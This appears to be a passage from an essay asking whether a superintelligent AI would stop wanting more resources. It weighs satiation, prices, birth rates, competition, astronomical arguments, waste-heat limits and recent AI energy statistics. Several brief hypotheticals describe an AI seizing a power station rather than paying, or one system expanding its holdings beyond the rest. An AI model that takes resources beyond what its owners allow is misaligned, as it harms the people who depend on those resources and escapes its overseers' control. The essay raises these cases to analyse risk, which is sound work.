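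| Falling birth rates | The cost of running another copy | The sector |

Smith's claim is about what an agent would seek for itself. Of these causes, only prices directly affect an agent's behaviour, by limiting what it can afford.

### Bodies and time

A well-fed adult needs about 2,400 kilocalories a day and won't eat twice as much after a large pay rise. This is a simple example of satiation, though richer people often switch from grain to meat, which takes more land. But food is a small part of what people use. That daily diet provides about 116 watts. World energy use is about 20 trillion watts, or about 2,400 watts for each of some 8.2 billion people, which is roughly twenty times as much.

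Time also limits consumption only loosely. The 24-hour day restricts how long people travel but not how much fuel they burn in that time. In an hour, a person covers about 5 kilometres on foot and about 800 in an airliner.

Computer chips have a limit of this kind. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) puts the power of a modern AI chip at more than 1,000 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. The chip can't draw ten times its rated power, however much work is waiting. Some tasks also have a natural end. Once a program has alphabetized a list, more computing can't improve it. If AI systems only made things for people to read or watch, human attention might limit the whole sector. If everyone on Earth read for 16 hours a day at 250 words a minute, they would read about 2,000 trillion words a day, and any text beyond that would go unread.

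A person's stomach limits how much they can eat, but an AI system's owner can expand its capacity by buying more chips. AI agents also write a great deal that no person will read, such as drafts, notes for their own later steps and messages to other programs. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, suggest that time and mental capacity constrain exchanges between people, whereas exchanges between technological agents "could be boundless". In practice, chips and electricity would set some bound, but a shortage of either would not reduce demand the way a full stomach does.

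### Clean surroundings

Citizens who wanted clean air and water pressed for many of the laws that cut pollution. An AI system doesn't breathe, but dust clogs its fans, sulphur gases corrode its circuits, and its chips fail when they get too hot. A very capable AI that relied on such hardware would have some reason to avoid polluting its surroundings or overheating the planet.

That reason covers too little, though, because a sealed building with filters and cooling gives chips what they need even if the air outside is unfit to breathe. Chips have no use for forests, fish or topsoil, and the moist, oxygen-rich air that people depend on makes metal rust. Smith's case for developing space rests on this difference between machines and people, but the same difference means an AI could do without most of what makes the Earth pleasant for us.

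People who live near a data centre can still object to its noise or its use of water and power, and politicians may listen. This can hold the sector back whatever the AI is like, but only while the people affected have enough political power to stop the harm. People who worry about superintelligence expect them to lose that power.

### Prices

Prices are the cause most likely to apply to AI systems. They affect anyone who has to pay, including a company that buys chips and electricity to run an AI model. An AI agent with a fixed budget would also have to economise for as long as it had to pay for computing, even if it always wanted more. Standard economic models assume that people are never fully satisfied (local nonsatiation), yet still predict that they buy less of a good when its price rises.

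Higher prices could reduce people's consumption more than AI's, because a scarce resource goes to whoever will pay most for it. Suppose an hour of AI work uses one kilowatt-hour of electricity, has no other costs and earns $5. If the price of electricity rose from 10 cents to $2 per kilowatt-hour, the work would still make a profit of $3 an hour, but many households would have turned off their heating long before the price got that high.

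In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy imagines that the supply of physical resources stops growing while the economy keeps growing tenfold every century. If physical goods make up half of the economy at the start, they make up 5 per cent after one century and 0.5 per cent after two. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing compared with incomes, and "one person could afford to buy them all and then raise prices". Murphy concludes that prices would stop falling and growth would end. If AI systems or their owners earned most of the income in such an economy, they could be the ones who bought all the food and energy.

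A price also limits consumption only if the consumer can't take the resource without paying. We can safely assume this of most companies, but not of an AI powerful enough to seize a power station.

### Falling birth rates

Population growth can offset reductions in consumption per person, but it is slowing. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that world fertility was about 2.25 births per woman, down from about 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the level that keeps a population steady without migration. The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

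Fertility is generally much higher in poor countries than in rich ones. Women in Niger have about six children on average, while South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75. At that rate, each generation is little more than a third the size of the one before. But income explains less than this contrast suggests. India's fertility is already around 2, although it is far poorer than Europe. Finland's fell from 1.87 in 2010 to about 1.26 in 2023, while incomes there hardly grew. *The Economics of Fertility* (Doepke et al., 2022), a review of the research, found that the old negative link between income and fertility has largely disappeared among rich countries. Differences now depend more on how easily women can combine a career with a family.

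Economists usually explain the original link by the time that raising children takes. When wages rise, parents lose more income for each hour away from work, so they have fewer children and often spend more on each child's schooling. Better contraception, girls' education and falling child mortality also help explain why families became smaller.

Starting another copy of a model is the closest AI equivalent to a birth, but the number of AI systems need not grow explosively. Each copy needs chips and electricity to run, so a sensible owner stops adding copies when the next one would earn less than it costs. An owner with a fixed number of chips may also prefer a few large models to many small ones, much as parents choose to have fewer children and educate them well.

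Higher earnings discourage people from having children but encourage owners to run more copies of an AI model. A person who can earn more gives up more income by taking time off to raise a child, whereas nobody has to give up years of work to bring up a copy. Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour to run. If its work is worth $1.50 an hour, the owner runs none. If its work is worth $10 an hour, the owner keeps adding copies until competition among them reduces what the next one would earn to $2. Human populations rarely grow by more than 4 per cent a year, which doubles them in about 18 years, while the number of running copies could grow as fast as owners can get more chips.

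Falling birth rates help limit consumption in rich societies, but AI systems have no equivalent. Only the cost of hardware and power limits the number of copies. Satiation within each system wouldn't cap total consumption, because even if every copy used only one kilowatt, ten billion copies would use 10 terawatts, half of what humanity uses now.

### Competition, owners and laws

Competition lowers the energy needed for a given AI task, because a developer that wastes electricity has higher costs than its rivals, just as a drinks company does if it wastes aluminium. It may not lower total energy use, because a developer can also win customers by using more computing to offer a better product.

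Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year from one data centre. If only one builds a second, it earns $14 billion and its rival earns $4 billion. If both build, each earns $7 billion. Whatever its rival does, each developer earns more by building, so both build, and both earn less than before while consuming twice as much. A law limiting each to one data centre would leave both better off. These numbers are invented, and in a fast-growing market both developers might gain from building, which would make them even less likely to hold back.

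Something similar could happen among the AI systems themselves. Suppose a hundred systems start with one unit of resources each. Ninety-nine are content with that, and the other increases its holdings by 10 per cent a year. After 50 years it has about 117 units, more than all the others together. A random check of one system at the start would almost certainly have found a contented one. The other ninety-nine could prevent this by acting early, but only if they cared what the expanding system was doing, and systems content with their own share might not.

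*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) argues that, as a law of nature, competition favours whatever uses up the available energy fastest, so rising energy use is "not optional or cultural" for a long-lived technological society. Rich countries are difficult for this theory to explain. American energy use was slightly lower in 2017 than in 2008, although the United States kept competing internationally throughout. Defenders could reply that a decade is short and that world energy use kept rising. But governments can suspend the tendency for a decade in the world's largest economy, so it is at least open to policy.

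Zhu and Zhu expect AI to lower the world's energy use at first and raise it later. They treat total use as today's use, minus the waste AI eliminates elsewhere, plus the energy AI itself consumes. For example, planning better routes for 40,000 large cargo ships would take little computing and might save a lot of fuel. Later, as AI-run production grows to several times human-run production, they expect AI's own consumption to exceed the savings unless someone constrains it. They assert this pattern without measuring it. Even their most environmentally friendly future relies on regulation or some other economic limit to stop people from using the savings for more computing.

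Governments can already impose such limits by taxing electricity, refusing building permits and rationing connections to the grid. Owners can set budgets and switch machines off, and developers can include limits on acquiring resources in the rules they write for their models. These measures don't require an AI to want less, so they carry over easily from steelworks to data centres, but they don't support Smith's prediction that an AI would restrain itself. They also work only while the authorities can enforce them, and a country that hopes to attract data centres may not want to enforce them.

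### Advanced civilisations in general

Astronomers have had a version of this argument about extraterrestrials for decades. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations into three types by the power they use, with thresholds of about 4 terawatts for a planetary civilisation, 4 × 10²⁶ watts for one that uses the whole output of its star, and 4 × 10³⁷ watts for one that uses a galaxy. He wanted to know how far away civilisations could detect one another's radio signals (Ivanov and colleagues, 2020, *A qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations*). *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, still organises its survey along these lines, though it calls growth beyond the planetary type more speculative.

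Later writers turned the types into a continuous scale:

*K* = (1/10) log₁₀(*P* / 10⁶ watts)

Here *P* is the civilisation's power use. On this version, a planetary civilisation (*K* = 1) uses 10¹⁶ watts. Humanity uses 20 terawatts, which gives a *K* of about 0.73. Because the scale is logarithmic, a *K* of 0.73 corresponds to only 0.2 per cent of the power required for *K* = 1.

If civilisations climb this scale, it is odd that we don't see any. This is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised it in 1950. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) cites estimates that a civilisation could spread across the galaxy in 1 million to 100 million years. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so there has been plenty of time.

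Their solution is that exponential growth can't last. A planet has a fixed mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so a civilisation whose consumption keeps growing must eventually slow down or collapse. A slow-growing civilisation might not have reached us yet, and one that collapsed might have left no traces we have noticed. The silence would then mean only that nobody has kept up exponential growth across the galaxy. They cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert and the slowing growth of world population as evidence that intelligent beings can live without such growth. The projection they used had population peaking at around 9 billion in about 2075, a lower and earlier peak than the United Nations expects today.

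In this solution, collapse explains the silence as well as restraint does, but only restraint would reassure anyone worried about AI. Haqq-Misra and Baum say explicitly that a slow-growing civilisation could still colonise space. Likavčan (2025), in *The Grass of the Universe*, reads the solution as ruling out civilisations that colonise solar systems or galaxies, which goes further than the original argument.

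Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, accept that a single civilisation may well stabilise its population and energy use, as humanity seems to be doing while birth rates decline. But they argue that restraint would have to hold for every species, in every colony, at all times. Colonies around different stars couldn't coordinate, because messages would take years or centuries, and their cultures would drift apart. To fill the galaxy, each colony would need to launch only one ship every 10,000 years, for any reason. A civilisation with no population growth at home could manage that, and would have longer to do it than one that collapsed. They add that Europeans settled the Americas in small groups, for various social and political reasons, once ships could make the crossing, and not mainly because Europe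 was full.

The objection also applies to AI systems, since one expanding line of copies could offset the restraint of all the others. But it is weaker for systems on a single planet. Signals cross the Earth in a fraction of a second, so an authority could in principle monitor every data centre.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) also separates energy use from expansion. It describes ten scenarios for human technology 1,000 years from now, all using far less energy than the available starlight would allow. Even in a scenario where energy use grows by 1 per cent a year, the region of the solar system that people occupy grows faster. A civilisation that ranks low on Kardashev's scale may therefore still be expanding into a lot of territory.

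### Burnout or awakening

Wong and Bartlett offer a more detailed mechanism, based on cities. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues had found that wages, patents and crime grow faster than a city's population, in proportion to *N*^β, where *N* is the population and β is about 1.2. When the population doubles, these quantities rise by a factor of about 2.3, which is 15 per cent more per person. The usual explanation is that people in larger cities have more contacts with one another.

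If resources grow in this way and people use them to support further growth, population follows an equation of the form

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^β − *bN*

where *a* reflects the resources that people generate and *b* the cost of maintaining them. With β above 1 and a large enough starting population, the solution reaches infinity in a finite time. No real city can do that, so it has to change course through some major innovation or else shrink. The time available before the next crisis is proportional to 1/*N*^(β−1), so a city ten times as large has about 37 per cent less of it.

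Wong and Bartlett conjecture that the internet is turning the whole world into one such city. Crises would come faster and faster until innovation couldn't keep up, and civilisation would collapse in what they call asymptotic burnout. A civilisation that understood this in time could choose stability and well-being over growth, a change they call homeostatic awakening. Either outcome would prevent a galactic empire, which would explain why we don't see one.

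Their examples of partial awakenings are the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the reduction of nuclear arsenals from over 70,000 warheads to under 14,000, and the 1982 moratorium on whaling. These are good examples of restraint, but in each case governments recognised a danger and agreed on limits. People did not lose interest in refrigeration, security or profit. Market forces were also already reducing whaling before the moratorium. The examples support the view that foresight can lead a society to restrain itself, and foresight is more plausible in a very capable AI than satiation. But foresight serves whatever goals the AI has, so it might stop an AI from damaging its own power supply without giving it any reason to protect ours.

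AI also makes burnout more likely in this theory. Wong and Bartlett think exchanges between machines could raise β. If β rose above 2, they argue, the intervals between crises would shrink to zero within a finite time, and no series of innovations could save the civilisation.

The paper proposing the hypothesis says there is no evidence yet that it is true. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* (Jackson and Criado-Perez, 2024) replies that findings about cities needn't hold for whole civilisations, because national governments can learn from one another's mistakes and control growth in ways a city can't. Even the city pattern varies. Crime in Indian cities has an exponent of about 0.87, meaning that larger cities have less crime per person. Jackson and Criado-Perez also describe ancient collapses such as Babylon's as local reorganisations, after which successor states took over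 much of what was left. If they are right, continued growth remains a real possibility, and burnout and awakening are not the only options.

### Progress without more energy

Ivanov and colleagues question the assumption that progress requires more energy. They propose ranking civilisations by how they deal with their environment. Animals mostly use it as they find it, and people modify it with clothes and buildings. A more advanced civilisation would modify itself to suit the environment. Someone who could alter their body to live comfortably in the cold, for example, wouldn't need heating. The most advanced civilisation would merge with its environment. The researchers note that biology has made great progress with far less energy than particle physics, and suspect that the assumption is popular because physicists and astronomers have led the search for aliens.

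This is the closest parallel to Smith's AI that rewrites its own desires, because the civilisation changes itself instead of taking more from the world. It shows that civilisations can progress without using more energy, but not that they usually do. But Ivanov and colleagues describe the final stage as converting the dead matter of the universe into thinking matter, on the assumption that intelligence ultimately aims to spread. A civilisation could do this with very little waste heat and still leave no ordinary planets for anyone else.

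Anders Sandberg and colleagues have proposed that advanced civilisations may be dormant. They argue that computing takes less energy in a colder universe, so a patient civilisation would save its resources for the distant future. It would look content from the outside, but it would be waiting so that it could do more later.

### What the silence is worth as evidence

Astronomers have looked for the heat that a very large civilisation would give off. Wright and colleagues report that earlier searches found no likely sign of energy-collecting structures around 365 sun-like stars within about 80 light years. Ivanov and colleagues cite a study estimating that at most 0.3 per cent of nearby disc galaxies have a galaxy-wide civilisation.

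Restraint is one of many explanations for why we haven't found alien civilisations. Life may be rare, or technological civilisations may destroy themselves. Haqq-Misra and Baum list other possibilities, including that colonisation spreads in patches and has missed us, that aliens have left the Earth alone as a kind of nature reserve, and that probes a few metres long are in the solar system undetected.

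How strongly the silence supports restraint depends mostly on how common one thinks life is. Someone might consider it equally likely that advanced civilisations stay small and that they spread visibly. If they see only a 10 per cent chance that another civilisation ever arose in our galaxy, they would expect silence in either case, and observing it should raise their confidence in restraint from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. If they put that chance at 90 per cent, their confidence should rise to about 91 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, so the silence is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

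### The physical limit to growth

Haqq-Misra and Baum's claim that exponential growth must end is better supported. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. If energy use kept growing exponentially, this heat would eventually match what the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, supply the figures (this is Steven Smith of the space company Blue Origin, not Noah Smith). People use about 633 exajoules of energy a year, which is a steady 20 terawatts. About 5.47 million exajoules of sunlight reach the Earth each year, and it absorbs 70 per cent of them, or 3.83 million. That is about 6,050 times what people use. If energy use grows at a rate *r*, the time until the two are equal is

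*t* = ln(6,050) / ln(1 + *r*)

Murphy uses a growth rate of 2.3 per cent a year, close to the historical average, because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. At that rate, energy use would grow by a factor of 6,050 in about 3.8 centuries, since 6,050 is 10 to the power of 3.78.

| Growth in energy use per year | Years until it equals the sunlight the Earth absorbs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 875 |
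| 2.3% | 380 |
| 3% | 295 |
| 15% | 62 |

The last row reflects Nachtrieb and Smith's suggestion that AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3 to 15 per cent a year. Demand from data centres has been growing at about 15 per cent a year, but they are still a small part of total demand. World energy use could grow that fast only if AI came to dominate it and manufacturers could build chips and power stations quickly enough.

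Efficiency would not delay the limit by much. If everyone halved their energy use tomorrow and growth then resumed at 2.3 per cent a year, the limit would come 30 years later.

Waste heat would harm people well before it equalled absorbed sunlight. By Murphy's formula, the Earth's average surface temperature at that point would be about 63 °C, compared with 15 °C now. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. In their model, waste heat would cause that much warming when it reached about 9 per cent of absorbed sunlight, which would take roughly 270 years at 2.3 per cent growth.

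Solar power on the ground helps, because it mostly uses sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. It adds heat only when dark panels absorb light that would otherwise have reflected back into space. But the supply of sunlight is limited. Covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would leave no light for crops and, according to the same model, cause about 27 °C of warming. Moving into space would also only delay the limit. Murphy calculates that at 2.3 per cent growth, energy use would exceed the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years and that of every star in the galaxy 1,100 years later. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no one could reach most of those stars in time.

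Murphy uses these figures to illustrate how absurd it is to extend past growth into the future, and expects growth to stop long before waste heat becomes a serious problem. Growth in energy use has already slowed over the past 50 years.

An AI would face the same physical limit however much energy it wanted, so we couldn't infer from a plateau in its energy use that it was satisfied. An AI satisfied with one terawatt and an AI that wants as much energy as possible but can get no more than 120,000 terawatts would both eventually stop increasing their use, but only the second would accept another power station. If the second AI used fossil or nuclear energy and increased its use by 2.3 per cent a year from today's world total, it would cause 6 °C of warming about a century before its own heat matched that from sunlight.

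## How much energy and computing AI uses as it improves

AI's energy use is tiny beside those physical limits, but it is growing quickly. Data centres, which run all online services, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024, according to the IEA's 2026 report on energy and AI. Those that specialise in AI used 50 per cent more than the year before. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie puts the total for these AI centres at 155 TWh, and AI's share at about 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity and less than 0.2 per cent of all the energy people use.

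These figures imply that AI-focused centres accounted for nearly three quarters of the growth in 2025. All other data centres together used about 6 per cent more than the year before.

AI's electricity use splits into three factors:

electricity = users × tasks per user × energy per task

Like the identity for environmental impact, this is true by definition.

### Fifteen times as many tasks

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, faster than any other efficiency gain in the history of energy. Total energy use still rose, so the number of tasks must have grown even faster.

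| Quantity | Change over a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per task | Fell to a tenth | IEA estimate (at least this much) |
| Electricity use of AI-focused centres | × 1.5 | IEA estimate |
| Number of tasks | × 15 | Implied: 1.5 ÷ 0.1 |
| Active users | × 3 | Reports from major providers |
| Tasks per user | × 5 | Implied: 15 ÷ 3 |

Between the two years, people's use of AI shifted towards video, long reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. The two implied figures are calculated as if the mix of tasks had stayed the same.

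A small change in the mix of tasks can account for most of the electricity AI uses. Suppose users ask 1,000 text questions a day, and each takes 0.3 watt-hours (Wh), for a total of 300 Wh. A year later, there are three times as many users, who ask 3,000 questions a day, but each question takes only 0.03 Wh, for a total of 90 Wh. If they also run twelve agent tasks a day at 30 Wh each, those tasks add 360 Wh, and total use rises by half, to 450 Wh. The agent tasks make up 0.4 per cent of all tasks but take 80 per cent of the electricity. Energy per text question has fallen by 90 per cent, but the average over all tasks has only halved.

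Published estimates of how much energy real requests use differ about as much. The first and last two rows are Ritchie's figures, doubled where necessary to include cooling and other equipment besides the AI chips.

| Request | Electricity |
|---|---|
| Medium text query | About 0.1 Wh |
| Median text query to Google's Gemini, reported by Google | 0.24 Wh |
| Average ChatGPT query, reported by OpenAI's chief executive | 0.34 Wh |
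| Long text query | Up to 0.6 Wh |
| Demanding agent task | About 100 Wh |

*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query for the most advanced models running at scale, which supports the middle of this range. It also found that some widely quoted estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed companies run their models much less efficiently than they do.

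Someone who asks a chatbot a hundred questions a day uses about 30 Wh. Ritchie compares this with a heavy user of agents, who might start four tasks an hour for six hours and use 2,400 Wh, enough to run a tumble dryer once. The agent user makes about a quarter as many requests but uses 80 times as much electricity.

The same people are also using AI more. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the work that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents at the prices customers pay. Monthly doubling would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, so it can't last long, and OpenAI's staff aren't typical users. But this growth shows how much use per person can rise when agents become good enough to take over a job.

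### Most of the electricity does not go to chatbots

Ritchie describes a calculation in the IEA's report that assumes people send chatbots 10 billion queries a day, about the number of Google searches, and that each query uses a generous 1 Wh. The total would be 3.65 TWh a year, about 2 per cent of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

Companies don't disclose where the other 98 per cent goes. Ritchie thinks it most likely goes to AI inside other products, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation, much of which runs without anyone asking for it. Video generation and business software probably take a share too. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing, which fits this explanation.

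Training probably accounts for less than half of the energy AI uses. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites figures that Facebook's researchers published in 2022. Across the company's AI systems, 10 per cent of the power went to experiments, 20 per cent to training and 70 per cent to running finished models. Most of those systems were of an older kind, including many that recommend posts, so the split at a company like OpenAI could be quite different.

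This bears on whether demand for AI will eventually be satisfied, as hunger is. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation of the IEA's findings, Kauf (2026) calculates that today's data centres have enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read. The IEA's forecast of further growth therefore depends on agents and other new uses, which aren't limited by how fast people read.

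### Test-time computing

A developer can improve a model's answers by training it longer or by letting it do more computing on each question after training, which researchers call test-time computing. In the simplest form, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It can also draft several answers and pick the best, or explore a tree of partial solutions and abandon the branches that fail. An agent also processes the results of its actions. All of these use more tokens, and therefore more electricity.

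Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that reasoning models make demand for computing "virtually unbounded". A shortage of good text to learn from naturally limited older models' demand, but reasoning models keep improving with more computation. They argue that developers will therefore put any efficiency gain into deeper reasoning.

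A simple calculation suggests a weaker conclusion. Suppose each doubling of the computing behind an answer adds the same amount to its value, so that *C* units of computing are worth *v* ln *C* to the user. If a unit costs *p*, the user does best to buy *C* = *v*/*p* units. When the price falls to a tenth, the user buys ten times as much computing and spends the same amount as before. If the energy per unit also falls to a tenth, efficiency saves no electricity on the task, as Wiesner and colleagues expect, but the task doesn't use more either. In this example, total electricity use rises only if people give AI more tasks or more valuable ones.

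People do seem to be giving AI longer tasks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each of 78 hacking exercises and 211 programming tasks. That number rises with the time the task would take a person. A model that can finish a day's work can therefore use far more computing on one assignment than an older model that could manage only ten minutes' work, even if the newer model is more efficient at everything the older one could do.

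Newer AI models generally use less energy and computing than older ones for tasks that both can do. Google reported that the electricity used by a median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, a figure the blogger Andy Masley discusses in a post on the Jevons paradox. However, the median doesn't reflect the heaviest use. If one prompt in twenty became a long agent task, the median would hardly change, but the average would rise sharply.

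AI developers publish figures for token use more often than for energy use. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 outperformed its earlier reasoning model o3 with 50 to 80 per cent fewer output tokens. That November, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5 at its highest effort setting beat the earlier Sonnet 4.5 on a programming test with 48 per cent fewer output tokens. But each Opus token cost two-thirds more, so the total cost of those tokens fell by only about 13 per cent. If the price difference reflects a difference in computing, the energy saving was also much smaller than the token saving.

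### Training with fewer operations

Developers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that the number of operations used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. According to Ritchie, that run used 310,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. Rottenberg and colleagues give 1,287 megawatt-hours for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the number of operations grew about 1,600-fold, but electricity use grew only about 240-fold because each operation needed about a seventh as much energy.

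Growth in the computing used for training no longer reliably tracks growth in ability. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had set records with less than a fifth of the computing used to train Grok 4. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations.

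The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. A commenter there points out that "most" does not rule out the company's largest models having used more.

Some of the progress came from the second stage of training, in which a developer rewards the model for successful work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored 137 to o3's 149. Since o3 reasons at length before it answers, part of its advantage came from computing that users pay for with each answer.

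A more capable model can therefore take less training than an older rival. This is the best example in AI of greater ability with lower resource use, but it concerns one step in making a product. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending could have paid for about 70 such runs.

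The rest goes to uses like experiments and running models for customers. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, so better training methods have not made Anthropic want less of it.

### Chips, money and power lines

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales growth has slowed a little since the surge of 2023. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

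The same chips also do more useful work than before. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year it examined, while the amount of agent work that capacity could support grew 4.6-fold. Each unit of computing therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much work.

These trends help explain the fifteenfold growth in tasks. If capacity grew 3.3-fold in 2025 while AI-focused centres used 1.5 times as much electricity, each kilowatt-hour supported about 2.2 times as much computing. The remaining factor of about 4.5 would have to come from each task needing less computing. This division is rough because it combines estimates from two organisations and some of the chips may not have been running yet.

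Companies pay for this growth partly in the hope of future profits. The IEA puts capital spending by the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025, and expects it to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, which would bring it to over $700 billion. Five of these companies together now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. The companies chose to build this capacity, so its growth is not evidence that AI systems seek resources for themselves.

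Supply limits AI's energy and computing use more than lack of demand does. The IEA reports long waits for gas turbines and grid connections. It also reports a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, and expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) concludes that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

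The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, nearly double the 2025 figure and about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. It expects use by AI-focused centres to triple, growing about 25 per cent a year instead of 50. Ritchie notes that even the agency's high and low scenarios for 2030 are within about 100 TWh of the central one, because data centres take years to build and companies have already started building many of those that will be running by then.

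Such a slowdown would reflect shortages rather than satiation, and the IEA thinks growth could speed up after 2030 as suppliers catch up. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips due within two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones. The estimate doesn't show whether there is enough work for them, which would be a better test of satiation than the electricity figures.

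Data centres use a much larger share of resources in some places than they do worldwide. Ritchie reports that they take more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, and could account for as much as half of the growth in American electricity demand over the next five years. They also need water, one of the resources on Smith's list. Rottenberg and colleagues cite IEA estimates that data centres consumed about 560 billion litres in 2023, including water for power generation and chip manufacturing, and could consume 1,200 billion in 2030. Both totals are a very small share of the world's fresh water, but data centres use a large share of the supply in some dry places.

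### Why electricity use stayed flat in the 2010s

Data centres have grown rapidly before without using much more electricity. Between 2010 and 2018 their computing rose by 550 per cent and their electricity use by only about 6 per cent, to roughly 205 TWh, according to figures that Wiesner and colleagues cite. Computing grew by about 26 per cent a year and computing per kilowatt-hour by about 25 per cent, so the decoupling of electricity use from computing was very nearly absolute.

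Some of that improvement could happen only once. Companies moved their work out of small, half-idle server rooms into large cloud data centres, which share machines among many customers and waste less energy on cooling. At the best large centres, cooling and other overheads now add only about 10 per cent to the electricity that the computers use, so eliminating them would save about another 9 per cent of the total.

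The flat period ended before chatbots arrived. Data-centre electricity use grew by about 12 per cent a year from 2017. Rottenberg and colleagues attribute this growth to cloud computing, online video and social media as well as AI. Electricity use reached about 415 TWh in 2024, twice the 2018 level.

Wiesner and colleagues offer two reasons why efficiency no longer keeps up. The first is that hardware is approaching physical limits and software has little left to gain. This fits poorly with the IEA's tenfold annual fall in energy per task, which is far faster than anything in the 2010s. The second is that demand no longer levels off as it used to. There are only so many people, and each can watch only a few hours of video a day, but an agent can keep using computing while its owner sleeps. This second reason is more convincing because the recent growth has come despite faster efficiency gains,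 so it must come from demand.

Forecasts of AI's energy use may be wrong, as earlier forecasts for computers were. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) note in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* that analysts in the dot-com years predicted a huge rise in computers' electricity use that never happened, because they had poor data and underestimated efficiency. Optimists have also been wrong, or at least early. In 2022 a group led by David Patterson predicted that the carbon footprint of training would "plateau, then shrink". The figures for Claude fit that prediction better than those for Grok 4, but nobody outside the companies can add up all their training runs.

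### Is AI an example of the Jevons paradox?

AI's efficiency and its total use of energy and computing have both risen sharply, the same pattern Jevons saw with coal in Scottish ironmaking. Luccioni and colleagues consider such an effect in AI highly plausible. But as with coal, nobody can observe how much AI would have used without the efficiency gains.

Lower prices alone cause backfire only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, so estimates of that elasticity provide a partial test. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, collects estimates for cloud computing, in which customers rent machines over the internet. A study of Amazon's early cloud service put the elasticity at 1.2 in 2013. More recent work found average values between 0.629 and 0.942 for different groups of machines, and another recent study found about 0.5.

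Suppose the price and the energy per task both fall to a tenth, and nothing else changes.

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | Falls by 68% |
| 0.629 | × 4.3 | Falls by 57% |
| 0.942 | × 8.7 | Falls by 13% |
| 1.2 | × 15.8 | Rises by 58% |

Price alone could explain a fifteenfold increase in tasks only if the elasticity were about 1.18, which is close to the 2013 estimate and well above the newer ones. With an elasticity of 0.942, something else must have raised demand by a further factor of 1.7, and with 0.5, by a factor of 4.7.

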